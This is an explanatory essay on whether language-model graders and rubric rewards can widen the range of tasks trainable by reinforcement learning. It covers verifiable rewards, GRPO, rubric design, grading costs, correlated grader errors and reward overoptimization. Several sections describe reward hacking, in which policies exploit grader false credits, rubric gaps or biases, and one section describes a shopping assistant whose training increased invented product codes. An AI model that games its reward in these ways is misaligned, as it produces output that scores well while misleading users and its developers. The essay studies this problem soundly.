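# Will AI graders keep widening the range of trainable tasks? Arguments, evidence and predictions to 2028

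## What makes a task trainable, and what widening or stalling would mean

In reinforcement learning, a computer system makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, use it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate that writing. Reinforcement learning can improve the model beyond imitation, as it did for Go-playing programs in the 2010s, provided that something can tell better attempts from worse ones. That is easy for a game or a sum but not for a medical consultation or a research plan, so developers now use other language models to judge the attempts.

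### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a problem, usually reasoning at length before each one. The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. Some procedure then gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes higher-reward answers slightly more likely and lower-reward ones slightly less likely. Developers repeat this over a great many problems.

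In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a problem, y an answer sampled from the policy π_θ, and r(x, y) the reward. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for drifting far from the reference model π_ref, which is usually the model at the start of this training stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this form for rewards that a program computes. One common method, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from it.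 This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies exploration as the main difficulty of such training, since successes on hard problems may be rare.

The result of training then depends on r, the reward. In the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, r came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a checking function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". An automatic check computes a verifiable reward by comparing the answer with a known one, running a test suite or calling a proof checker. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required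 layout, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. Their model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They credited hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

Mathematics and code improved first largely because of cost. If a person has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. With an automatic check, computing power becomes the main limit, as the policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A program also returns the same score every time and is hard to game where, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), "the proxy equals the goal". A task can have a definite answer that a program can't check. Toner's example is a chemical synthesis,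 which either works or doesn't, but has to be tested in a laboratory. A program can immediately check whether a poem obeys fixed constraints, even though the poem has no single right answer.

By December 2026, models had become good enough at checkable tasks that a mathematician at Anthropic had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

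### Verifier's law and three tasks

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this pattern into a general claim that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The word "law" overstates the evidence, which is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed and that most of these are easy to verify. Wei also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few tests of AI on hard-to-verify tasks. The claim is more useful as a checklist of the five properties that Wei says make a task easy to verify. Three tasks show how much these properties can vary.

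| Property | Proof checked by software | Medical answer | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes, once people accept the formal statement | At the extremes; disputed in between | Hardly, before someone carries it out |
| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | Yes for short proofs, no for giant ones | Only if a model does the grading | No, weeks of expert work |
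| Scalable: many checks at once | Yes | Only if a model does the grading | No |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality | Very nearly | Moderately | Poorly, if judged on paper |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, pass or fail | Yes, with points | Yes, but the ranking is unreliable |

The Riemann proof is an extreme example of the first column. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it within about a day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

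Software can't settle whether a formal statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The same post counts about 38 of 290 AI-generated OpenAI theorems whose accompanying Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. So even the cleanest reward depends on a human judgment, though a small one that people need to make only once per theorem. The checkers have had bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of them in 2026 and the formally verified checkers that followed, but had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to.

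Medical answers are a middling case that has been measured unusually well. HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI, contains realistic health conversations and criteria that physicians wrote for judging the replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had decided whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them, mostly over borderline replies rather than clearly good or bad ones. Part of that pattern follows from the method, because the analysis measured a reply's quality by the same physicians' votes, but a weaker pattern remained when the case being examined was left out of the quality measure. This matters for training, which has to rank several answers from the same model that will often be close in quality. Some of the disagreement looks removable, since missing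 context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of it, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. However, the removable part accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

The research proposal does worst. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea in language-model research, written either by an expert or by an AI system. The work took 103 hours on average, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Before execution, the AI ideas had scored higher overall, 5.4 against 4.6 out of ten. Afterwards they scored 3.4 against 4.0. With so few projects the final difference is not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' steeper fall is, and scores before and after execution correlated only weakly. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet,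 which newer models have long since overtaken, so the result is weak evidence about AI ideas today. It is more useful as evidence about judging, because the reviewers were human experts, and a grader that copied their first impressions perfectly would still have rewarded many of the wrong proposals. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) improves proposals before execution but does not claim that the improved ones would lead to stronger finished research.

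These positions can change. Wei observes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a broad set of tests does for a program. Developers who train models on open-ended work are trying to build an equivalent for tasks that have never had an answer key.

### Graders, rubrics and Goodhart's law

A grader is a language model that scores another model's output. Graders appeal to developers, who can use them to score anything from a legal analysis to a joke. A grader doesn't have to be able to do the work itself, since judging is often easier than making. Toner compares it to a person who can't design a logo but can tell a professional one from an amateur one. But a grader's score isn't guaranteed to track what the developer cares about, and Toner treats whether it does as an empirical question to be answered separately for each type of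 problem.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one prompt or one kind of task. In HealthBench, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries positive or negative points. The grader marks each one as met or not met, and these decisions are combined into a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer". Experts or models can write rubrics, and those written by models are called synthetic rubrics.

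Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. It can happen with automatic checks, as when an incorrect program passes weak tests. With rubrics, it can happen through a grader error, where the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or through a rubric gap, where the rubric leaves out something that matters and even flawless grading produces a misleading score.

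The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, a rubric might give a point for advising the patient to see a doctor. Before a model is trained against the rubric, answers that include this advice may well be more medically careful. After enough training, the model gives the advice to everyone, even people with minor injuries, so the point no longer distinguishes careful answers from careless ones.

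### The two views, and what would prove each wrong

An imperfect reward can still be useful despite Goodhart's law, as long as it is, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task". As a working definition, a task is trainable if its reward tracks real quality well enough that reinforcement learning reliably raises that quality. The frontier of trainable tasks is the boundary between tasks that meet this condition with current methods and tasks that do not.

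Those who expect widening think graders will improve fast enough to keep extending the range of trainable tasks. Graders are language models, so they benefit from general progress in those models, and developers can also add checks and better rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as already extending reinforcement learning to areas with no verifiable signal. It says rubrics also strengthen reinforcement learning in mathematics, where they can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer. In its conference talk *New Frontier of AI*, Scale AI, which sells training data, accepts that progress has been limited where verification is weak or delayed, and proposes rubrics that change during training as a remedy.

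People who hold the stall view accept most of this record, but they predict that the range of trainable tasks will stop widening, or widen much more slowly, when it reaches tasks where graders' scores no longer track quality. Past that point, they expect more training to raise scores but improve little else. They share the premise, stated by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in *Verifiability*, that a model can practise a task only if some automated process can reward each attempt, and that everything else has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over. A grader can serve as that process only while its scores track quality. They can still expect enormous further progress in mathematics and code.

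Hard-to-judge work can improve without becoming trainable, because skills learned on other tasks can carry over to it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was "almost certain" of a path to tasks such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He reasoned that skills already generalize from tasks that people can verify to tasks that they cannot. He could be right about that even if graders stall completely, so any fair test has to distinguish carry-over from gains made by training on the hard-to-judge tasks themselves. The distinction matters all the more because *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains in mathematics and code barely depended on the training prompts, whereas open-ended quality did depend on how the model was trained.

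If a developer trains a policy to write legal memos, for example, with a grader supplying the reward, the reward will almost certainly rise, but that alone doesn't show that legal memos have become trainable. They have if lawyers who don't know which version of the policy wrote each memo prefer the later ones for their substance, not their length or polish, and if that preference holds up as training continues. The trained policy should also beat a copy that received the same amount of training on mathematics and code alone, which would show that the gain isn't just carry-over from training on other tasks. A second developer should be able to repeat the result. Where expert time is too expensive, the memos can be judged by a reference grader, which is a stronger model or panel that plays no part in training and whose verdicts have matched experts' on this kind of work. For a research proposal,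 even expert opinion is not enough, and the test has to wait for the outcomes of the research.

"Kind of task" also has to be defined carefully, or either side could win the argument by redrawing the boundaries. If medical answers are already trainable, legal memos would be a new kind of task, but another set of medical questions would not. Similarly, judging a research plan's likely results is a different kind of task from judging its clarity.

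Progress would have stalled if the memo-writer's reward kept rising while the lawyers' blind ratings levelled off or fell, and stronger graders, extra checks and better rubrics did not change the point at which the two diverged. One failed run would not show a stall, because the rubric may have been poor. A reasonable threshold for a stall is that no new kind of hard-to-judge task passes the test in the two years to the end of 2028, despite serious attempts at several. A lack of published results should not count as failure, because companies disclose little about how they train their products.

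At least two other outcomes lie between these, and they may well be more likely than either. The range of trainable tasks could keep widening but more slowly, with each new kind of task taking longer to make trainable than the one before. Or it could widen only where somebody pays experts to write the rubrics. HealthBench gives an idea of how much expert work a single field can take. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that it involved 262 physicians from 60 countries and has 48,562 criteria. To distinguish this second outcome from full widening, researchers could train matched policies on synthetic and on expert-written rubrics and have experts compare the results blind. Some rubrics already combine the two approaches. For the Chinese medical test set in *MedRealMM* (2026), a model drafts each rubric and physicians revise it until they approve, which reduces the experts' work but still requires their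 involvement.

In 2025, Toner guessed at an outcome close to this middle ground, in which automatic grading reaches some additional areas that make up a small share of what people want from AI, and smaller hand-curated datasets cover much of the rest with the help of carry-over. How much expert labour that takes depends on how many tasks each dataset can cover. Experts need to supply relatively few datasets if one can teach a model to be a personal assistant. But if booking a flight and scheduling a meeting each need their own, the range of trainable tasks grows only as fast as people can write datasets.

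## How rubric rewards turn a checklist into a training signal

Training against a rubric works like other reinforcement learning, except that a grader marks each answer against criteria written for that prompt and a formula combines the marks into the reward. Developers usually prepare the prompts and criteria before training and keep them fixed, although some revise the criteria as the policy changes. Small choices in this process can determine whether the update favours the better answer.

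### Choosing prompts and writing criteria

Developers mostly take prompts from existing collections. *Rubrics as Rewards* used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions from public datasets. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept only prompts on which the policy passed between 20% and 50% of the criteria before training, to avoid those on which every answer earns the same reward. The policy was tested on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares answers to difficult user requests. It scored 71.0 before training, 76.5 after training on the filtered prompts and 69.7 after training on unfiltered ones. Changing the exact limits made much less difference than removing the filter.

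Experts can write the criteria by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench. It is cheaper to give a model a good reference answer and ask it to list what makes the answer good. One question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The model turned this into seven criteria. The two heaviest, with a weight of 5 each, require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150. Lighter ones cover the patient's data and the reason for correcting only partly. A grader without medical training can check whether an answer recommends about 150, but it won't notice if the reference answer is wrong.

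Other developers give a model two answers, one better than the other, and have it write criteria that separate them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses pairs that people have ranked and keeps a rubric only if a model judging with it picks the same winner. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same test. This removes rubrics that are plainly wrong, but if people chose an answer because it was longer or more polished, a rubric that rewards length or polish will pass. Zhang and colleagues instead contrast answers from stronger models with answers from the model being trained, so that the criteria describe what that model lacks. When they wrote rubrics from the stronger answers alone, the Arena-Hard score dropped by 5.4 points.

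### From marks to a reward

The grader then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, send the grader the whole rubric at once and ask for a short explanation with every verdict. They tell it to count a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them, but if the criterion lists examples after "such as", one example is enough. Zhang and colleagues use a separate call for each criterion, to keep one verdict from influencing the next. The choice may not affect accuracy much, since agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points when Mahmoud and colleagues regraded medical answers one criterion at a time.

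They combine the verdicts with this formula:

reward = (sum of positive weights met + sum of |negative weights| avoided) / (sum of all |weights|)

Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe faults it should avoid. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so avoiding a fault with weight −4 earns 4 points. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

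Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the policy writes two answers. Both suggest a written demand, and neither invents a law. Answer A includes the legal deadline for returning the deposit. Answer B lists the evidence the tenant should collect but gives the landlord's deadline only as "promptly".

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B with one false credit |
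|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the legal deadline | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists the evidence to collect | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests a written demand | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

Graded correctly, A wins. If the grader accepts "promptly" as a deadline, B gets a perfect score and A comes second.

Negative weights are hard to use in practice. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with penalties and one without, and the one without scored higher on HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2). They attribute this to the grader, which is less accurate on negative criteria. The wording of faults can also cause grading errors. *Rubrics as Rewards* phrases faults as things to avoid, so that an answer earns points for meeting the criterion. But the fault in the bicarbonate example reads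 "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, and a grader that took this literally would give the points to an answer that omitted the risks. Many rubrics now have only positive weights, including all those that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria met.

Instead of adding up scores for each criterion, developers can show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* tried both, and the overall score did somewhat better. It also needs no hand-set weights, which in the paper's sum were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. An overall score can also reflect differences between errors that a checklist treats alike. In the deposit example, an answer with the wrong deadline and an answer with no deadline both get zero on the first criterion, though the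 wrong deadline could make the tenant lose the case. But developers can't trace a bad overall score to a particular criterion, which makes grader errors harder to find and fix. A ten-point scale also produces more ties than a weighted sum.

### From rewards to an update

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

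The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, applying the same advantage to every word in an answer. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network. It limits each update by removing the incentive to change a word's probability beyond a set amount. It also usually includes the KL penalty on drift, which Li and colleagues left out.

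If the group contains only answers A and B, the average reward is 10/14, A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. The false credit raises the average to 12.5/14 and changes A's advantage to −1 and B's to +1. One wrong verdict therefore reverses the update and trains the policy to leave out the deadline.

Real groups are larger. Li and colleagues sample 8 answers per prompt, Mahmoud and colleagues sample 16, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. Suppose one answer out of eight resembles A and the other seven resemble B. If the grader scores them all correctly, A's advantage is about +2.65. If it wrongly credits one of the seven with the deadline, A's advantage falls to about +0.67 and the wrongly credited answer gets +2.44. Training still encourages A, but it encourages the worse answer much more. If the grader makes the same mistake with all seven, A's advantage becomes −2.65. Scattered errors therefore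 mostly weaken the signal, but a consistent error on a type of answer the policy often writes can reverse it. An error that changes every score in the group equally does no harm, because the average changes by the same amount.

Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts where the answers hardly differ in correctness, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Suppose all eight answers are equally good and the grader wrongly credits one with the 2-point criterion. That answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as A's when A was the only one to state the deadline, and it would be +2.65 however many points the criterion was worth. Near-ties like this are likely to be common on open-ended tasks.

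False credits are frequent enough for this to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, gave false credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. Their rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, so GPT-OSS-120B would give more than one false credit per answer on average, and GPT-4o-mini would give two to three in medicine and about five in science. Some of these will cancel out within a group. These rates also come from answers written before training, before the policy could learn which mistakes the grader makes.

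### What synthetic rubrics save

The medical set in *Rubrics as Rewards* contains about 155,000 criteria, three times as many as HealthBench, and physicians wrote none of them. In a smaller comparison in the paper, policies trained on synthetic rubrics scored about the same as those trained on physician-written ones, as long as the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer. Synthetic rubrics written without one were less useful. Expert knowledge is therefore still needed, but it can come from existing answers. This saves experts a lot of work in medicine and science, where datasets of questions with worked answers are plentiful. It should save them less work on tasks like research planning, where few reference answers exist and nobody may know yet which plans were good.

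Asking a model for a rubric tends to produce a poor one. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that such rubrics can omit relevant aspects of quality or include criteria that are generic or combine several requirements. Li and colleagues built a collection of about 110,000 rubrics in three stages meant to prevent these problems. First, a model writes criteria using an example answer and a list of principles, such as that each criterion should test a single thing. Several different models do this for the same prompt, and another step merges their lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria that only exceptional answers would meet. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle edge cases efficiently?"

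The last stage is meant to keep good answers from tying. If the criteria were easy, a strong policy would soon meet nearly all of them in every answer, and GRPO would have almost no score differences to learn from. On the finished rubrics, a model with 235 billion parameters averaged only about 0.6. Each stage also improved the policies trained on its rubrics. Training on rubrics that a single model wrote without guidance led to a HealthBench score of 60.9, while training on rubrics from the full procedure led to 66.2.

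The hardening stage can only use the best answers that current models write, so developers may have to repeat it as policies improve. *Rubricon* notes that much of the literature has not tested how well synthetic rubrics score answers from future, stronger models. This gap matters for the widening view, which depends on model-written rubrics staying useful as the models being trained improve, or at least being easy to replace.

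### What grading costs

Rubric grading takes a lot of compute, whereas comparing a number with an answer key takes almost none. Li and colleagues use 64 prompts per update with 8 answers each, and their rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria, so one update requires over 15,000 verdicts. Zhang and colleagues use 128 prompts with 8 answers each and a separate grader call for every criterion. With ten criteria per prompt, they would need about 10,000 calls per update and 600,000 over their 60 updates.

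*JURY-RL* (2026), a study of training on mathematics without known answers, measured how much time grading adds. Having a 72-billion-parameter model grade 128 answers, one per question, added about 80 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 100. A rubric run instead grades every answer in every group. Automatically checking the same 128 answers with Lean initially took longer, adding about 200 seconds, but this fell as the system reused stored results.

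Developers have found several ways to make grading more efficient. In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, grading begins as soon as each answer is finished and runs alongside other training work. The grader also processes the conversation once and reuses that computation for each criterion. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter grader to copy a 32-billion-parameter one and has it mark all the criteria in a single pass. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces written verdicts with a small classifier attached to a frozen language model. In that paper's comparison, a grader that wrote out its judgments took 10.7 times as long as the classifier and produced a lower-scoring policy.

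It is less clear how small graders can be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues for inexpensive graders based on tests in three professional fields. Zhang and colleagues also got equally good policies from graders with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. But when Li and colleagues trained a model with a 7-billion-parameter grader, it scored 60.3 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 with a 120-billion-parameter grader. A 235-billion-parameter grader did about as well as the 120-billion one, but they rejected it because it was several times slower. Mahmoud and colleagues say developers still use weak graders partly because of cost.

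### How the wording of the prompt limits the rubric

A small grader does best when the rubric leaves it little to decide. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. A grader can easily check whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonding, but it has to know the science to judge whether the explanation is "scientifically accurate". In their tests, graders agreed with each other more often on criteria that state the content to look for, although the tests included only 59 vaguer criteria.

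Nobody can write such specific criteria for a prompt like "explain machine learning", because too many different answers would be good. *QUBRIC* therefore changes the prompts as well as the rubrics. One original prompt, written in broken English, was about what testosterone level is safe for men. When a model was told only to make this prompt narrower, it produced a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 medical guideline. The resulting rubric required the exact figure and its source. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no difference in scores to learn from. In another case, the narrowed prompt referred to a complaint email that wasn't included, and the criteria rewarded the policy for saying that it couldn't see the email.

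*QUBRIC* avoids this by collecting answers from several strong models and extracting the main points a full answer should contain. It then picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic situation that calls for them. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor sees a reading of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre in an Olympic powerlifter. The new rubric has 13 criteria, such as ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone, and 10 of them distinguished between the four sampled answers. Across a sample of prompts, the share of criteria that check a chain of reasoning rose from 6% to 25%, while the share that check a single fact fell from 67% to 38%.

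How the prompts were written made a large difference to training. With the original prompts, rubric training slightly lowered the policy's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, from 71.0 to 68.6. The reward rose on the training prompts but fell on held-out ones, and the answers grew 56% longer. Polishing the wording without narrowing the question did no better, at 67.1. Realistic situations written without the main points reached 73.6, and the full method reached 76.5. The full method's advantage over the starting policy looks less secure than its advantage over the other versions, because the gain fell from 5.5 points to 2.6 when the researchers later repeated the evaluation with a newer judging model.

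Specific criteria can still miss problems. Zhang and colleagues also trained a shopping assistant, and criteria written for each request made it more helpful by their measures. But the share of replies with duplicate recommendations rose from 3% to 13%, and invented product codes rose from 11% to 29%. Adding five general criteria for all requests brought both below their starting levels, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The researchers could write those five because they had noticed these problems.

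Rewriting a prompt also changes the task. Advising a doctor about one powerlifter is a narrower task than telling an anonymous man what level is safe, and the original question may require skills that the rewritten one doesn't, such as finding out why he is asking. If training on the narrow version improves answers to the broad one, developers can make many open-ended tasks trainable by rewriting their prompts. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. After training on rewritten general requests, the policy improved by an average of 6.3 points on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that it had not trained on. The result comes from one training run, and a language model graded two of the three tests.

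## Theoretical reasons for graders to keep up or fall behind

A grader that ranks today's answers well may rank next year's badly, because training changes the answers. Whether better graders will make up for this is partly a theoretical question. The argument for the widening view has four premises:

1. Judging is often easier than doing. A reader can tell that a story is dull without being able to write a better one.
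2. Splitting quality into criteria makes judging easier still. "Does it state the legal deadline?" is a simpler question than "Is this good advice?"
3. Each stronger model is also a stronger grader, so general progress in AI improves graders too.
4. Developers can give a grader tools, reference answers and more time than the policy had.

The argument for the stall view has three:

1. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake, so it amounts to a search for the grader's mistakes.
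2. Policies and graders are similar models trained on similar text, so a grader tends to miss the errors that a policy tends to make.
3. Some qualities can't be written down as criteria, and others can't be seen in the output at all, such as whether a proposed experiment will work.

All seven premises could be true at once, so the disagreement is mostly about how strong each effect is.

### Bias, noise and what averaging can fix

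Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader's errors can be random noise, as when it gives the same legal memo 7 points one time and 8 the next, or systematic bias. A grader biased towards confident prose will overrate a confident memo however often it grades that memo. In training, a bias towards some feature of an answer rewards the policy for producing more of that feature.

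Averaging repeated scores from one grader reduces noise but not bias. Averaging several graders also reduces the biases peculiar to each one, but not those they share. Suppose each grader's error has a shared part and an independent part of its own. For J graders, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give

variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the independent part) / J

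If the graders' shared error and each grader's independent error both have a variance of 1, the error variance of their average score is 2 with one grader, 1.25 with four and 1.01 with a hundred. It never falls below 1. If every grader overrates confident memos by one point, the scores look the same as they would if confident memos were one point better, so finding the bias takes outside evidence, such as an expert's opinion or a real outcome.

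The shared part can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would carry only as much as about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models got the same 51 pairs wrong, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

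Combining graders from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between graders from different developers as between graders from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and a cheaper, specialized kind of grader made errors on the same cases. Possible causes include shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

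### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Bias and noise both lower ρ, the correlation between score and quality. To see what that costs, suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. If score and quality are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and are linearly related, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that

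expected gain in quality = ρ × (expected highest of N standard normal draws)

The gain is in standard deviations of quality, compared with picking an answer at random. For 16 answers, the last term is about 1.77.

| ρ | Expected rise in score | Expected rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |

In the proof, quality is ρ times the score plus a remainder independent of the score. Choosing by score doesn't favour any particular remainder, so the remainder adds nothing to quality on average. The score rises by the same amount in every row, so a rising reward is weak evidence of progress.

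Extra sampling is a poor substitute for a better grader. At ρ = 0.3, a developer would need more than 400,000 answers to match the gain from 16 answers at ρ = 0.8. However, the gain is never negative as long as ρ is above zero.

Real graders don't follow the formula closely. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests on computer programs, a learned checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect checker's gain when choosing among 4,096 candidates, while language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% when choosing among 32. How well a grader ranks the best few answers to a single prompt matters more than its overall correlation, which can be high just because the grader recognizes which prompts are easy.

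### Why the correlation can fall during training

Choosing among answers leaves the policy unchanged, but training changes it, which can lower ρ even if the grader makes no more mistakes. Suppose the quality of a policy's legal memos has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the grader's errors are independent of quality and have a standard deviation of 3. Then ρ is 4/√(16 + 9) = 0.8. After some training, every memo gets the basics right, so the standard deviation of quality falls to 1 and ρ falls to 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. Choosing the highest-graded of 16 memos gained 5.7 points on average before training and gains 0.6 after it. This drop is partly a sign of success, but further progress requires a grader that can make finer distinctions.

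Training can also destroy the relationship that made a feature useful (Goodhart's law). Once the policy has learned to sound confident in every memo, the highest-scoring memos may even be those that leave out doubts the client needs to know about. In that case ρ falls below zero, and training on the score makes the memos worse. Wang and colleagues caused quality to decline during training by deliberately adding biases to a grader.

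### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. True quality first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the curve

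gain in quality = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and original policies, a measure of how far training has moved the policy. α describes the initial benefit of training, and β describes how quickly overoptimization cancels it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy's quality could rise further before it fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise doesn't explain the fall. They show that a higher score always means higher expected quality if quality is normally distributed and the noise is both independent of quality and either normal or very small. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should help. They calculate that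 doing so k times would add βd log k to the final gain, assuming the coefficients stay the same.

Later work has extended this result and qualified it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as

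√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving the policy much further than log M risks overoptimization. The predicted dependence on M fitted well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when random errors reversed about a third of the labels. More data therefore keeps helping, but when data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and the authors leave actual training to future work.

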